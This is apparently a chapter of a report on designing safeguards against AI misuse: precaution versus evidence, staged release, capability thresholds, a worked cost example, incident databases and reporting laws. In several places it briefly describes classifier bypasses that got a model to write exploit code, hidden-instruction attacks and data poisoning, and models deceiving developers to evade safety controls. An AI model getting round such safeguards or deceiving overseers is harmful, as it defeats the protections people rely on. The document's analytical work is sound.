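Simulation can reveal harms that individual tests miss. The damage from burning fuel becomes apparent only when someone adds up everybody's use, and Bommasani and colleagues think regulators should look at AI the same way. For example, a tester who examined single requests for synthetic restaurant reviews would see nothing wrong, because each review misleads only a few diners, but millions of them could make all reviews worthless.

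Predictions can also direct the search for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who found that scientists went looking for damage to the ozone layer because they had predicted it. But looking for predicted harms can mislead, as it did when OpenAI monitored GPT-3 mainly for propaganda.

### Harm that cannot be undone

These arguments favour close monitoring more than blocking. The case for blocking a kind of misuse that nobody has yet committed rests largely on harms that are rare, permanent or both.

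In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt (2024) argues that lawmakers systematically overlook rare and extreme events because conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Years without a disaster do little to correct this mistake. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten years without a disaster are therefore little help in distinguishing a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

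Kolt gives the example of researchers who adapted a drug-discovery model to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, which was a hazard rather than an incident. However, making and releasing a poison takes much more than designing it, and failed attempts or foiled plots would probably leave some record, though perhaps a sparse one, before anyone caused a rare disaster.

Kolt adds that some losses are beyond compensation, so the law has to prevent them. Ordinary misuse can cause such losses too. When someone makes a sexual image of a classmate and shares it, the company can close the account but cannot retrieve the copies. The harm from spam for a fake cure is easier to limit afterwards, because a filter can catch later messages and a bank can sometimes return the money.

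Releasing a model can be as hard to undo as the harm from its misuse. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that developers cannot recall published weights. If misuse then appears, the developer can learn from it but cannot use what it learns to fix copies already in circulation. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten a classifier the next day, so waiting for evidence of misuse is much less risky.

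Waiting can also entrench a bad design. Kolt cites a dilemma described by David Collingridge, in which nobody can foresee a technology's social consequences early in its life, but by the time they are apparent, changing it has become slow and expensive. Bommasani and colleagues find this pattern in the internet, whose first protocols served a small, trusted community. In 1988, a student released a self-copying program meant to count the machines online, and it compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted him, but the internet's weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as businesses and the public began using it.

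Restrictions can also do permanent harm. Kolt mentions research on pandemic lockdowns, some of which inadvertently did harm by reducing access to healthcare. A patient who gives up after a chatbot refuses to discuss her symptoms may be permanently harmed as well. Irreversibility is a reason to adopt a safeguard only if the safeguard prevents harm that is harder to reverse than the harm it causes.

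### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which over 100 experts contributed, recommends no particular policy in response.

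In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Major laws typically take years. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published their first update between editions, they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that even a yearly expert report could not keep up. Incident records also lag, because last year's fraud cases show what criminals did with the voice generators available then.

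But predictions go out of date too, and a company can revise its safeguards much faster than a parliament can pass a law. The dilemma is harder for some misuses than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media, though data on how common those harms are remain limited. For many risks from future systems, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A company can learn much about fake nudes from existing victims, but it has no comparable record for biological weapons made with AI.

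In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Evidence-based design would have required evidence of harm first, but these developers in effect treated the lack of evidence of safety as enough reason to act. *Regulating AI* describes a more demanding version of this approach, in which those who promote a technology must show that its benefits justify its spread.

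One objection to waiting for documented misuse concerns consent. A company that releases a generator partly to learn how people misuse it is running a kind of experiment. University researchers who wanted to test whether cloned voices fool parents would normally need the parents' consent. The company doesn't ask for consent, and a parent who gets a call from a cloned voice may never have used its product. Bengio and colleagues make a related economic argument that developers may have too little incentive to prevent non-consensual sexual images because the harm falls on the victims. Bommasani and colleagues add that people can do much to protect themselves from some risks by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society.

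This argument cannot justify every precaution, because people who lose a useful tool when others fear its misuse did not choose that loss either. It is most persuasive when a company could have found the problem by testing with volunteers, as was probably true of the Sora 2 videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

### Where imagined harms end

Anyone can think of a terrible use for almost any product. A recipe generator might help a poisoner, and a translation tool might help a terrorist cell. If designers must guard against every misuse someone can imagine, they have no obvious place to stop, and whoever is most anxious ends up setting the policy. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in 2024 that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested largely on "research questions and hypotheticals". He wanted regulators to understand those risks before departing from existing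 rules.

Kolt accepts part of this objection. He says the precautionary principle puts safety above everything else and so gives too little weight to what society loses by not using a technology. Restrictions can also be dangerous, for instance by slowing the development of tools that would make AI safer.

One reply is to attach conditions to the precautionary principle. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which concerns the legal status of AI systems, draws on a European Commission document from 2000. Its version applies when the harm is uncertain but serious or irreversible and inaction carries a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures. Blocking most recipes would fail this test, because poisoners gain little from them and many cooks would lose a useful tool. Blocking sexual images of real people made without their consent would easily pass. Pictures of politicians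 are harder to judge, because a convincing fake on the night before an election may do damage that no correction can repair, but many such pictures are jokes.

The argument depends mainly on comparing action with inaction, which seems to require the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Kolt prefers the maximin principle, which needs no probabilities because regulators simply choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, considers the principle a bad guide to most public policy but vital in some cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the risks. The principle still depends on which outcomes people think to include. If a critic imagines that a blocked model would have stopped the next pandemic, the worst case may result from blocking it.

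Testing gives a firmer limit than either rule on which misuses a company needs to consider. If its testers have tried hard enough to get the system to help with a misuse, the company can use Goldstein and Sastry's stages to set aside those the system cannot assist, or assists no better than a search engine would. The remaining list may still be long, and ranking it means weighing likelihood against severity, for example with an expected-loss calculation. But the company can start monitoring for a misuse well before it has grounds to block it.

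## Staged release and capability thresholds as a middle course

AI companies have two established options between only watching for a misuse and blocking it from the first day. One is iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system in stages and observes how people use it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The other is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards if tests show the system has reached it, even if no harm has occurred. The company chooses this level in advance.

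### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that could write several coherent paragraphs. It had built four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the smallest. The larger versions wrote more reliably, and OpenAI feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse on social media. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

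Between releases, OpenAI staff looked for misuse by watching forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and those people seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussions to press coverage of the launch, and they had declined by mid-May. Four outside institutions also studied the model. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, found that each increase in the model's size did less than the last to make its text harder for people to detect.

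This evidence lowered OpenAI's estimate of the threat from amateurs and small-time spammers. It was much weaker evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who were the most capable of misusing GPT-2 and the least likely to discuss it on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They also predicted that somebody would eventually build an easy interface for producing synthetic text at scale, which would let unskilled people misuse such models. OpenAI itself launched such an interface the next year, with GPT-3, and later caught hundreds of people misusing it.

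Staged release works only while the developer controls the later stages. During OpenAI's delay, students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Serious research on a model's social effects generally takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

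### OpenAI's second thoughts and its critics

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of too much caution. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in one sudden jump, so it thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected gradual improvements, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

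Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped plan the GPT-2 release and disputed this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was itself iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps. The 2019 paper supports him, since it justifies the delay by the dangers of fake news, impersonation and spam. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the new account implied that a company should keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

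The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for present systems but thinks OpenAI drew the wrong lesson from GPT-2. Critics in 2019 wanted the full model published at once, when nobody knew what it would do. It turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI learned this while it could still withhold the largest version. The caution was reasonable given the uncertainty, even though no harm followed. The delay did have a downside, because programmers and writers were already building tools for code completion and grammar correction on the smaller versions.

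Mowshowitz's main criticism is that AI is improving exponentially, so a company that waits for visible effects will inevitably respond too late. If a type of fraud doubled every month, for example, and a company needed three months to notice it and train a classifier, the fraud would by then be eight times its original size. The argument is weaker for misuse that grows slowly or that a company can stop within days. Mowshowitz himself says that a company can release a system much more aggressively if it keeps the model on its own servers.

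He also expects some new models to differ so much from their predecessors that old precautions stop working. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar point to Nolan, saying that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. Mowshowitz considers the method sound only if the company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

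OpenAI's post contains a partial reply. The company wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it might restrict some systems to trusted users. It referred readers to a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for its release criteria.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks and paused access when the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. The company used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. These were malfunctions rather than misuse, and pausing is easier when the only users are a company's own employees. Still, the episode supports the argument for learning from use, because the earlier tests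 had missed the failures.

### How a test result triggers a safeguard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that links safeguards to test results. The policy sets capability thresholds, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic can't yet establish that the model is far enough below it, the company must apply stricter protections. The policy can therefore require these protections before anyone has attempted an attack.

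In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protections, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but had warned that a near-future model might, so it began preparing before any model required ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the ordinary protections of ASL-2, according to the two models' system card.

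The new safeguards against misuse were deliberately narrow. Classifiers checked prompts and answers for help with long, multi-step weapons work, not for single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. ASL-3 required stronger protection for the model's weights as well, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. One measure limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's secure systems, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice.

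Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. So a safeguard based on a prediction can come with a way to withdraw it. OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's texts got one only after a pilot study. But Anthropic itself set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time of the release, points out that such policies were voluntary for US companies.

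Thresholds can also be vague. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, teams worked on biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the company has not said beforehand which results would reach the threshold, it is making a judgement after seeing them. The judgement may still be good, but the company gives up much of the advantage of having a threshold.

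### One model in two versions

By 2026, Anthropic was using test results to decide who could use which abilities. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the successor, released in June as two versions of the same underlying model. The general public got Fable 5, with strict safeguards, while a small group of vetted users got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its own models with strong hacking abilities.

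When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in under 5 percent of sessions. The biology safeguard was much broader than in 2025, partly because of a test on viruses used in gene therapy. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and it outperformed specialised systems without training for the task. Anthropic reasoned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so it blocked most biology questions, including many it knew were harmless.

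Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models because it could not check its users' nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests were right, the bypass added little risk. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and accepted more false alarms in ordinary programming.

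Over the following months, Anthropic loosened its safeguards. It rewrote the rules that distinguish permitted from blocked biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, these changes cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block at launch, arguing that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The next release, Fable 5.1, interrupted programmers over security about 60 percent less often, partly because Anthropic now let everyone search for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the underlying model was more capable in biology than its predecessor but still below the next risk tier, so the restrictions on research biology remained.

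This sequence combines the anticipatory and evidence-based approaches. Anthropic based the original block on a prediction, then narrowed it as the company got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

Tiered access makes a broad safeguard less burdensome, but only for users the company accepts. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations could use it. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

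Capability thresholds are much less useful for pictures of politicians. Any modern image generator can produce a convincing one, so a test of that ability would trigger the safeguard every time and wouldn't help the company decide whether the safeguard is worth having. To decide that, the company has to weigh the harm from such pictures against the safeguard's drawbacks.

### An invented calculation

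In this invented example, a safeguard costs $0.5 million a month in lost legitimate use and prevents 80 percent of a harm. A company can switch it on now or wait, and wants to minimise the expected total loss to victims and legitimate users over 12 months.

Harm A might be a type of fraud. It has a 20 percent chance of appearing, and if it appears, it starts at once and does $1 million of damage a month. A company that waits needs two months to detect the fraud and switch on the safeguard.

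If the company acts now, it pays for the safeguard all year, at 12 × $0.5m = $6m. A fifth of the damage would still get through if the fraud appeared, which adds an expected loss of 20% × 12 × $1m × 20% = $0.48m. The total expected cost is $6.48m.

If the company waits, it loses nothing unless the fraud appears. In that case, it suffers two months of full damage, or $2m. Over the other ten months, it pays $0.5m a month for the safeguard and suffers $0.2m a month of remaining damage, which adds another $7m. The expected loss is 20% × $9m = $1.8m, so waiting is much cheaper.

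Harm B is a single catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of happening during the year and would cost $100bn. A company that waits can't switch on the safeguard in time, so its expected loss is 0.1% × $100bn = $100m. If it acts now, it pays $6m for the safeguard and still bears a fifth of the expected harm, or $20m. Acting now is much cheaper, at a total of $26m.

The same safeguard is therefore a bad choice against one harm and a good choice against the other. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others unchanged, to reverse the answer.

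| Input | Harm A: acting now becomes cheaper if | Harm B: waiting becomes cheaper if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | it rises from 20% to over about 91% | it falls from 0.1% to under 0.0075% |
| Size of the harm | it rises from $1m to over about $15.6m a month | it falls from $100bn to under $7.5bn |
| Monthly cost of the safeguard | it falls from $0.5m to under $32,000 | it rises from $0.5m to over about $6.7m |
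| Share of harm prevented | no value reverses the answer | it falls from 80% to under 6% |
| Detection | no delay within the year reverses the answer | a usable warning comes in time in over 92.5% of cases |

The result for Harm A looks secure, but it could change if several inputs were wrong at once. If the fraud did $5 million of damage a month, acting now would cost $8.4 million. Waiting would cost $5 million with a two-month delay but $9.2 million with an eight-month delay, so slow detection would make acting now cheaper. The calculation also excludes the cost of monitoring. If only the company that waits had to pay for it, acting now would be cheaper once monitoring cost more than $0.39 million a month.

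For Harm B, the most uncertain input is the chance of the catastrophe. If the true figure were 0.005 percent, waiting would cost $5m and acting $7m. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent and one who says 0.005 percent both expect a year without disaster, and as Narayanan and Kapoor showed, we could not tell from their track records which to believe. People who agree on the arithmetic can therefore still disagree about whether to act or wait.

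The middle courses change these inputs. A test before release can lower the estimated chance of Harm B if it shows the system would not help an attacker. Tiered access reduces the $0.5 million because some legitimate users keep the abilities they need. Releasing a system to a few people first limits the damage Harm A can do before anyone notices it.

### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between evidence-based and anticipatory designers is about what real figures would replace the invented ones. For a harm like A, they need to know what incident records and company logs capture, because a fraud that seldom appears in them may be rare or just hard to detect. For a harm like B, they depend on predictions and must decide how much to trust them without many past cases to check them against.

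They also need to know how much harm a needless restriction does, which Jang did not quantify when she defended OpenAI's looser image rules. Finally, waiting makes sense only if someone can measure the harm in time to stop most of it. The calculation allowed two months for that, so a company that can't tell within two months whether a fraud is growing has no good reason to use the figure.

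## What public incident records show and miss

Outside the AI companies, most of what people know about misuse comes from news reports, which three public databases collect. Volunteers submit articles, court filings and social media posts to one of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide which ones describe an event in which an AI system allegedly did harm or nearly did. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

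The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automated. A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). Like the AIID, it takes submissions from the public, which people then review. It defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public.

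The number of entries in a database can differ greatly from the number of harmful events. The OECD's monitor processes articles in a four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story a week later as a second incident. It also includes general articles about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. These are malfunctions rather than misuse, but they illustrate the counting problem. The search returned 77 entries for 2025, and three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and trend stories.

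The AIID has fewer duplicates, but a single entry can cover many events. The same search found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025. A language model read them and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of that total came from two entries that summarised problems across whole platforms.

### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Suppose a criminal clones a young woman's voice, phones her father and persuades him to send money for bail.

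1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. The father probably will, once he reaches his daughter.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. The father may assume that the caller was a good mimic.
3. **Recording.** Somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Few people record their phone calls, and a police report may say only "telephone fraud".
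4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach someone who reports it. The father may be too embarrassed to talk to a journalist, and his bank has no reason to.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. A volunteer may never see a story in a small local paper.
6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition. An article on the general rise in such calls may not describe any particular event.

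Because the losses multiply, only one in 64 cases would reach the database if half of the remaining cases passed each of the six filters. Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely differ between kinds of misuse.

Harm easily reaches public incident records if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online until the company issues a statement. Well-documented cases can still be held up at attribution or disclosure, as when a government keeps a terrorism case quiet for national security reasons. Slow, diffuse harm is mostly missing from the records, especially if it affects poor or remote communities.

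A fake video of a famous politician should therefore pass all six filters within days. A sexual image of a schoolgirl may never be disclosed, because she and her parents have good reasons to keep it private. Fake restaurant reviews may never be detected. Failed attacks also go unreported.

### Simple methods and familiar aims

The best-known study of reported misuse, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used its own collection of media reports rather than the three databases. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, found reports with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and added a keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Two of the researchers read every report and noted the tactics and, where possible, the goal.

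In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited abilities that the systems offer everyone, such as imitating a voice or producing a lot of text quickly. The other cases were attacks on AI systems themselves, for example with hidden instructions that make a model misbehave. Almost all of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world attacks, and neither was the sort of criminal sabotage that security researchers worry about. One was a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their pictures, which damage any model that trains on them without permission. The other was a chatbot that offered uncensored answers.

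The most common goal was to manipulate opinion, at 27 percent, followed by profit at 21 percent and fraud at 18 percent. These percentages are shares of 249 recorded uses of a tactic, so a case involving several tactics counts more than once. Cyberattacks accounted for three of the 249. Impersonation was the most common tactic. In one case, automated calls imitated President Biden, apparently to keep people in New Hampshire from voting. In another, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI imitation of a colleague.

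Some of the uses that Marchal and colleagues recorded may not have broken any company's rules. For example, two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for gun control. A company would have to decide whether it objects to such uses before better detection could help.

A later study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), did use the databases. It combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. It left out the OECD monitor because it is automatic and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers read each case and noted every failure that contributed to it. Malicious use was the most frequent, with 198 incidents (40 percent). Problems with how developers collected and used data came next, with 86, and false statements by a model contributed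 to 56. The researchers recorded a failure of safety guardrails in only 13 incidents and successful adversarial prompting in 19.

Those last two figures are easy to misread. A reporter who writes about a fake nude usually sees the picture but not the prompt, so the researchers could seldom tell whether someone had got around a safeguard or used a tool that had none. When a report did not establish whether anyone was hurt, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

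### Victims who never used the system

Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. An earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found the opposite, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to generative AI. Harm to non-users matters for safeguards because warnings, age limits and terms of service reach only users.

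In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, and classified each by its main failure. They attributed 779 (59 percent) to how people and organisations had deployed or governed a system, for instance by offering a chatbot to young teenagers without suitable limits. They attributed another 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's own behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data.

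Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the harms to children that reports most often document. Most safety tests check what a model does with a prompt, and most of these incidents seemed to start elsewhere. But they inferred this from their own labels and did not check how the models involved had performed in tests, so the study does not show how many had passed.

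The labels are also uncertain. Two team members coded the incidents independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150, using scales on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The coders scored 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on the type of failure. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, and scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The coders scored 0.58, on a slightly different scale, on whether to flag a case as a plausible worst case when reports left the harm unconfirmed. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failures provisional. The coders disagreed most about neighbouring labels within the same broad group, such as "improper" and "malicious" use, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the finer counts.

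A single label can also hide where a safeguard would have worked. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of female classmates into nudes, then shared the pictures. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use, but they propose restricting what the image generator will produce and verifying that the person depicted has consented, both of which the app's maker controls. The 59 percent figure therefore does not mean that developers could have done nothing in those cases.

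### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must tell investors in public filings about risks that could matter to the business, including risks from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to check whether companies had disclosed the types of harm that their systems later caused. They merged the three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents, mostly using language models to sort incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. In 1,901 cases, the company involved had published filings before and after the incident.

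In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as a self-driving car crash, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, including disinformation. For fraud, scams and manipulation, 42 percent of incidents never had a matching disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a scam hurts its victims but rarely the company whose system the fraudster used. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

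The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But the filings are better evidence of what companies think could cost them money than of which safeguards they have. A company can mention fraud in a filing and do little about it, or work hard to prevent disinformation without telling investors. The comparison also leaves out companies not registered with the US securities regulator, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

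### From a count to a safeguard

If a developer of image and voice generators spends most of its safety budget on defending against exotic attacks on its models, the findings of Marchal and colleagues are a good reason to move some of that money to preventing impersonation. The evidence on bystanders is a reason to check whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed to its use, and to give people without an account a way to complain.

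A single recorded case can be enough to justify a safeguard. Marchal and colleagues describe people who cloned voice actors' voices and made the clones read out the actors' home addresses, an abuse few forecasters would have thought of. A company could respond by blocking cloned voices from reading out street addresses, which would inconvenience few legitimate users. The company can decide this without knowing how common the abuse is, so gaps in the record matter little here.

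Ranking misuses by their number of entries is much riskier. Suppose that criminals commit 1,000 voice frauds in a year and 1 percent of them reach a database, while propagandists make 50 fake videos of politicians and 60 percent do. The database would contain 10 frauds and 30 videos. A company that relied on it would conclude that the videos were three times as common, when the frauds were twenty times as common. These numbers are invented, but we would expect the six filters to produce a difference of this kind. Marchal and colleagues say that the tactics they found most often may simply attract more media attention. Opinion manipulation may top their list partly because journalists write about politics.

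Rare entries are also ambiguous. Marchal and colleagues warn that attacks on AI systems may often go unpublicized, and that reporters are unlikely to hear about someone who uses AI to disguise malicious code. Their data include three uses in cyberattacks but end in March 2024, two years before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. That low count would have been a poor reason to release the model.

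Even an accurate count of incidents may lead a company to strengthen the wrong product. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make a fake nude, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. If that is typical, a stricter classifier in ChatGPT would prevent few of these images. The count would better support action by developers before they release open models, or by the app stores and payment companies that deal with "nudify" services.

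Trends in these records are also hard to interpret, because the number of entries can rise when journalists become more interested or more people use AI, even if each use is no more harmful than before.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could in principle avoid several of the filters, since a company would have to report a harm whether or not a journalist had heard of it. But the laws in Europe and the United States cover little ordinary misuse.

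| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, and models that deceive their developers to evade safety controls |
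| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

Under EU law, incident reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and those on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine the two sets or publish them. They add that the law's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

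California's law succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The $25 million video-call fraud fell far below that threshold, and fake nudes, cloned-voice scams and election deepfakes would normally fall outside the law too.

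Members of the public can also report incidents in California, but the office only has to review reports from developers. Both kinds of report are confidential, and New York's law doesn't require public disclosure either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer reporting an incident in California must state what happened, when, and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Even if another company could read such a report, it might not learn which safeguard had failed.

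The rules may still change. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor told state agencies in September 2026 to write AI safety regulations. China already has a broader rule, which since 2023 has required generative AI services to let users report problems and to tell the government about illegal content.

### Lessons from aviation and other industries

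Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries report incidents, among them aviation, nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. They identify seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
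- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it covers only actual harm or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is mandatory
- whether reporters can remain anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

The first choice affects most of the others. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so few reporting systems work well both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff can report problems voluntarily to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

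It has not been easy to copy. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. The AI industry also lacks the strong unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

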